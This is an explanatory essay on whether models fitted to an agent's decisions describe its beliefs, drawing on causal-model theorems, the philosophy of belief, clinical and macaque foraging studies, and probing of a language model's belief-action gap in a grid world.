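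Richens and Everitt measure how good an agent's decisions are by regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The changes to the environment include fixing or altering any variable that matters to the outcome, and hiding some of the agent's information. If regret stays below a small amount δ under all these changes, the errors in the agent's causal model are at most roughly proportional to δ. The theorem has exceptions, but they require exact coincidences, such as two effects that cancel perfectly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

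The proof uses the points at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose treatment A works only for patients with a hidden condition, and really works for 80% of them, while treatment B works for half of all patients. A researcher varies the share of patients with the condition and tells the agent what it is each time. If the agent believes that A works for a share x of patients with the condition, it will switch from B to A when

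x × (share with the condition) = 0.5

An agent that knows the truth will switch when 62.5% of patients have the condition. An agent that never loses more than 1 recovery in 100 must switch somewhere between 61% and 64%, so its choices imply a value of x between 78% and 82%. If it could lose up to 5 in 100, the range for x would be 73% to 89%. The researcher can work out the whole causal model by repeating this with different combinations of changes.

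Richens and Everitt apply the theorem to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on her new patients to learn how they differ from her previous ones. To keep making good decisions, she must already know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

This supports the true-model assumption, but only for agents that have performed well under many different changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that the researcher knows the agent's goal, and that the agent's decisions don't alter the parts of the environment that determine its success. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the last restriction, extending the result to agents such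 as a factory robot that moves things around as it works.

Success with new goals is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success in new environments. *General agents contain world models* points out that an agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it can predict how its actions will change the world. It may not need to know which of two linked variables causes the other, but it would need to know this to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of them.

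The same paper describes a version of its method for agents whose models may be wrong. If we assume that an agent does well according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the method recovers that model whether or not it is true. We can interpret the switch between treatments in the same way. An agent that changes to A only when 83% of patients have the condition is acting as if A works for 60% of those who have it. Just before it switches, about 17 fewer patients in every 100 recover because of this mistake.

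## Does a fitted model describe the agent's mind or only its behaviour?

A hospital gives a trainee a card that tells her to clear a patient once the negative results outnumber the positive ones by two. She follows it without thinking about error rates. Her records will match those of the doctor who thinks that only 20% of sick patients test negative and who wants to be 90% sure. A researcher who fits a subjective model to the trainee's records could attribute the same false belief to her. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the model is meant to describe her mind or only her behaviour.

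### Three views of belief

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of as-if explanation. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles and forces with complicated formulas. Nobody thinks he does this, but the assumption predicts his shots well. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. By that standard, the model of the trainee is good if it predicts which patients she clears.

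Jerry Fodor, a realist about beliefs, held that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that helps cause one's behaviour. On this view, the model is true of the doctor only if something in her head represents the test's error rate and affects her decisions. Nothing in the trainee's head does that, so the model is false of her, however well it predicts her decisions.

Daniel Dennett took a position between these. He thought that beliefs are real patterns in what an agent does, which we can see if we treat the agent as rational and ask what it would believe and want. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than an item-by-item list would, even if the description gets some items wrong. A few numbers about the doctor's beliefs and threshold can replace a list of a thousand decisions, so they capture a real pattern.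 Dennett didn't require each belief to have its own representation. In one of his examples, a programmer says that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful and accurate, although no line of the program encodes anything like it.

Dennett also accepted that two sets of beliefs might fit an agent's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact making one set the correct one. But he would look at much more than the decisions in one clinic. If we ask the trainee how often sick patients test negative, she will say she has no idea, which doesn't fit the pattern that seemed to show a belief.

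### What is left if only predictions count?

Friedman's view threatens much of the case for subjective models. The objective and subjective models of the doctor who trusts her test too much both reproduce her habit of clearing patients after two negative results, so they are equally good for predicting what she does after a run of negative results. An as-if theorist might then choose the objective model because it has fewer adjustable quantities. He never claimed that the model described her beliefs, so he would not count its errors about them against it.

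He can still prefer the subjective model if he wants to predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose the hospital tells everyone that 40% of sick patients test negative, and later moves them to a clinic where they know that 80% of patients are healthy. The table shows what the two models of the doctor predict and what the trainee would do if she followed her card.

| | After learning the real error rate | Then, at the clinic where 80% are healthy |
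|---|---|---|
| Subjective model (false belief, 90% threshold) | Clears after 4 negatives in a row | Clears after 2 |
| Objective model (true belief, lower threshold) | Clears after 2 | Clears without testing |
| Trainee with the card | Clears after 2 | Clears after 2 |

The two models predict different responses to the hospital's announcement, so an as-if theorist who wants to know what the announcement will do has a reason to care which model is right. However, the objective model correctly predicts what the trainee does after the announcement, even though she has no beliefs about the test for that model to match. Only the second change shows that neither model describes her.

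A model that matches nothing inside the agent may predict one kind of decision, but it is less likely to predict what the agent does after every change in information, incentives and surroundings. An as-if theorist such as Friedman who wants to predict behaviour across enough of these changes will therefore want many of the same models as a realist.

Some differences would remain even then. One doctor might track a probability, while another adds points for negative results and subtracts them for positive ones. If the second doctor sets her points and cut-off by the logarithms of the same odds, the two will agree in every situation. A realist has to say whether they have the same belief in different forms. It seems sensible to say they do, since both track how likely the patient is to be healthy.

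### An explanation can't be correct only when it is convenient

The researchers who developed methods for estimating doctors' beliefs are cautious about claiming that their models describe the mind. Hüyük and colleagues write that INTERPOLE "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent" and only explains how the agent is effectively behaving. Jarrett and colleagues similarly call their fitted quantities an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and say they are not offering a scientific explanation of what goes on in a clinician's brain.

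Yet Hüyük and colleagues also say that INTERPOLE "correctly recovers underlying explanations for behavior", even when the agent is biased. They reject the rival estimate of the simulated doctor's threshold as 70% instead of 90%, calling it an incorrect explanation of the same effective behaviour. It can be incorrect only if a model has to do more than reproduce effective behaviour.

The two statements are compatible if they apply to different doctors. The simulated doctor is a program that contains a false error rate and a threshold of about 90%, so there is a fact about her beliefs that an estimate can match. The disclaimer is about people, whose reasoning may not contain any such numbers. The simulation therefore can't justify saying that INTERPOLE "correctly" identifies the beliefs of real clinicians. It shows that INTERPOLE can find a belief of the right form if there is one, but not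 that real clinicians have one.

Some uses of these methods need more than a description of past behaviour. A hospital that uses the method of Jarrett and colleagues to decide whether better information would help a doctor is relying on a claim about what would happen if she were given it. That claim can be true even if the fitted numbers don't match particular brain cells. The hospital could check it by giving the doctor the information and watching what she does.

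### Looking for a belief in the brain

Realists can also look for evidence in the agent's brain. Inverse rational control, the method that inferred false beliefs about two boxes of food from foraging behaviour, finds the artificial agent that best matches an animal. Xaq Pitkow, who helped to develop the method, told April Cashin-Garbutt in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021) that researchers then attribute that agent's beliefs to the animal. This gives them a hypothesis about what the animal's brain is doing. To test it, they need what he calls a "linking hypothesis" about how neural activity represents a belief. Activity might follow the probability of food or the logarithm of that probability.

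*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), by Zhengwei Wu, Pitkow and colleagues, describes how to compare an agent's modelled beliefs with its neural activity. Researchers first infer the agent's beliefs from its actions. They then examine how its neural activity encodes those beliefs, how the activity changes as the beliefs should change, and how it leads to actions. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow says that researchers can be confident if the modelled thoughts and their neural representations "run parallel to each other".

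The middle step matters because many signals would rise along with a belief. Three steps after emptying a box, the simulated forager thought it was 44% likely to contain food, and her confidence rose the longer she waited. A signal that only measured time would rise too. But suppose the box now shows a colour that is twice as common when food is present as when it is absent. This doubles the odds of 44 to 56, so the forager's belief should jump to 61%, while the colour would not affect the time signal.

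The 2020 paper tested the approach on simulated agents rather than on an animal and its brain. According to a seminar announcement on World Wide, the researchers trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found the properties of the network that implemented those beliefs. The method also recovered the agents' internal models and rewards, even though the agents foraged less well than they could have.

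This is stronger evidence than a good fit to actions, because the researchers could compare the inferred beliefs with something inside the network. But like INTERPOLE's simulated doctor, it shows only that the method can work on a system that carries out the right kind of calculation, and we don't know that monkeys do. To support a belief-based explanation of a monkey, beliefs inferred only from its actions would have to predict its neural activity in new sessions better than the true probabilities or a simple clock do. It would count against the explanation if the activity that led to its choices followed something else, such as the number of times it had pressed a button without getting food.

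### Two monkeys and two boxes

Experiments on real monkeys have come part of the way. Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, let two monkeys walk freely between two boxes 120 cm apart and press a button on either one for food. Food became available after a random delay, which averaged between 10 and 30 seconds depending on the box, and then stayed there until the monkey pressed. If the average delay is τ, the probability that food is ready after t seconds is

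1 − exp(−t/τ)

After 10 seconds, the chance that food is ready is 63% at a box with an average delay of 10 seconds and only 28% at one with an average of 30. The monkeys could not see whether food was ready and did not know the average delays, so they could use only how long they had waited and which box had recently given them food.

The monkeys behaved as though they expected a press to succeed after a long wait. When a press failed after a short wait, they waited 10% longer before the next press than they would have after a success. When it failed after a long wait, they waited 42% longer. They were also more likely to walk to the other box when a press failed after a long wait.

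Shahidi and colleagues recorded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex in 30 sessions and picked out the activity that represented waiting time and recent rewards. The true values of these two quantities were better than this activity at predicting whether a press would produce food, but the activity was better at predicting whether the monkey would then stay or switch. It predicted that choice as well as the activity of all the recorded neurons together did.

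We would expect this if the monkeys acted on their own imperfect estimates of how long they had waited, since food depends on the actual time. But brain activity might also predict a choice because the monkey is restless or already preparing to leave. Shahidi and colleagues removed the activity linked to walking and found no difference in head, arm or eye movements before the monkey stayed or switched. That makes preparation a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, since an animal can prepare to move without moving.

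The study also did not use inverse rational control, so it did not compare the neural activity with beliefs inferred from behaviour. A monkey could work out the probability of food from waiting time and recent rewards, but finding signals of these in its brain does not show that it does.

The researchers would have learned much less from behaviour alone. Animals often divide their effort between two sources of reward roughly in proportion to how much each provides, and the monkeys did too. Shahidi and colleagues simulated one agent that simply left a box after too many failed presses, and another that knew the exact probability of food at both boxes. The two agents divided their effort in nearly the same way, so an as-if theorist who wanted to predict only that division could use either, even though only the second has any beliefs.

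### When a language model knows the way is blocked

Researchers can examine every number inside an AI system, which makes it easier to compare what the system represents with what it does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid written as text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions. The main analysis covered 3,194 decisions.

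They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small programs trained to read its position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal activity. They estimated how much it valued each state from its choices, using inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

with both expectations taken over the decoded belief. In an example they constructed, moving up is worth 3.95 on average and moving right is worth 2.47. If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.48. They measured the gap twice, once when they forced the model to answer immediately and once after it had reasoned.

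| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded correctly (new states) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Moves predicted by the estimated values (new states) | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those implied by its decoded beliefs and values, although the decoded beliefs became vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action, rather than from missing information.

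These figures only weakly support that conclusion. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted 29% of moves, when random guessing would get 25%. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers estimated the values wrongly, not that the model ignored its beliefs. They also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are measured on different scales. The text showed the model exactly where it was, so the vagueness may come from the probes. When the researchers asked the model directly about neighbouring walls in 15 states, it was right every time, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

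The model's answers to direct questions are more informative. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common this is, and the question may have led the model to use information it had not used when it moved. Still, the three moves are hard to explain by a false belief about the wall.

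The researchers also interrupted the model as it reasoned through 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In a smaller set of decisions, they asked it six questions about the current state at each interruption: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers remained correct in 66 of those cases.

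That rules out errors about the nearest walls as the main reason for these switches. Other false beliefs could still explain them, because the best move also depends on which route is shorter, and none of the six questions covered that. The answers also helped to predict when the model was about to abandon a best move, which suggests that they had some connection to its choices.

A well-measured gap would count against the assumption that the agent is subjectively rational, but it would not refute every belief-based explanation. INTERPOLE does not make that assumption, and could describe an agent that knows about the wall and walks into it anyway. To count against belief-based explanation in general, a study would have to change what the agent believes and find that its actions do not change.

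Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's move rather than its beliefs about the grid. They edited its internal activity at a point where they could read how settled its choice was. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Replacing all of the activity over the last twelve words or word fragments worked 20.8% of the time. They point out that the model may still use this activity, since the results show only that their edits gave them little control. A more direct test would be to edit the activity that represents the key. If the model then headed for the door without collecting the key, this would be good evidence that the representation works as a belief.

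Changing the written reasoning had much larger effects. The researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model then gave the move from the inserted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 13% to 17%. The first tenth of the inserted reasoning was enough to cause this shift. Most of what the model writes before it chooses a move describes the grid, so it may have formed a false belief about where it was and acted sensibly on that belief. Or it may have continued the text towards the move that usually followed. Asking the model where it was after giving it the inserted reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.
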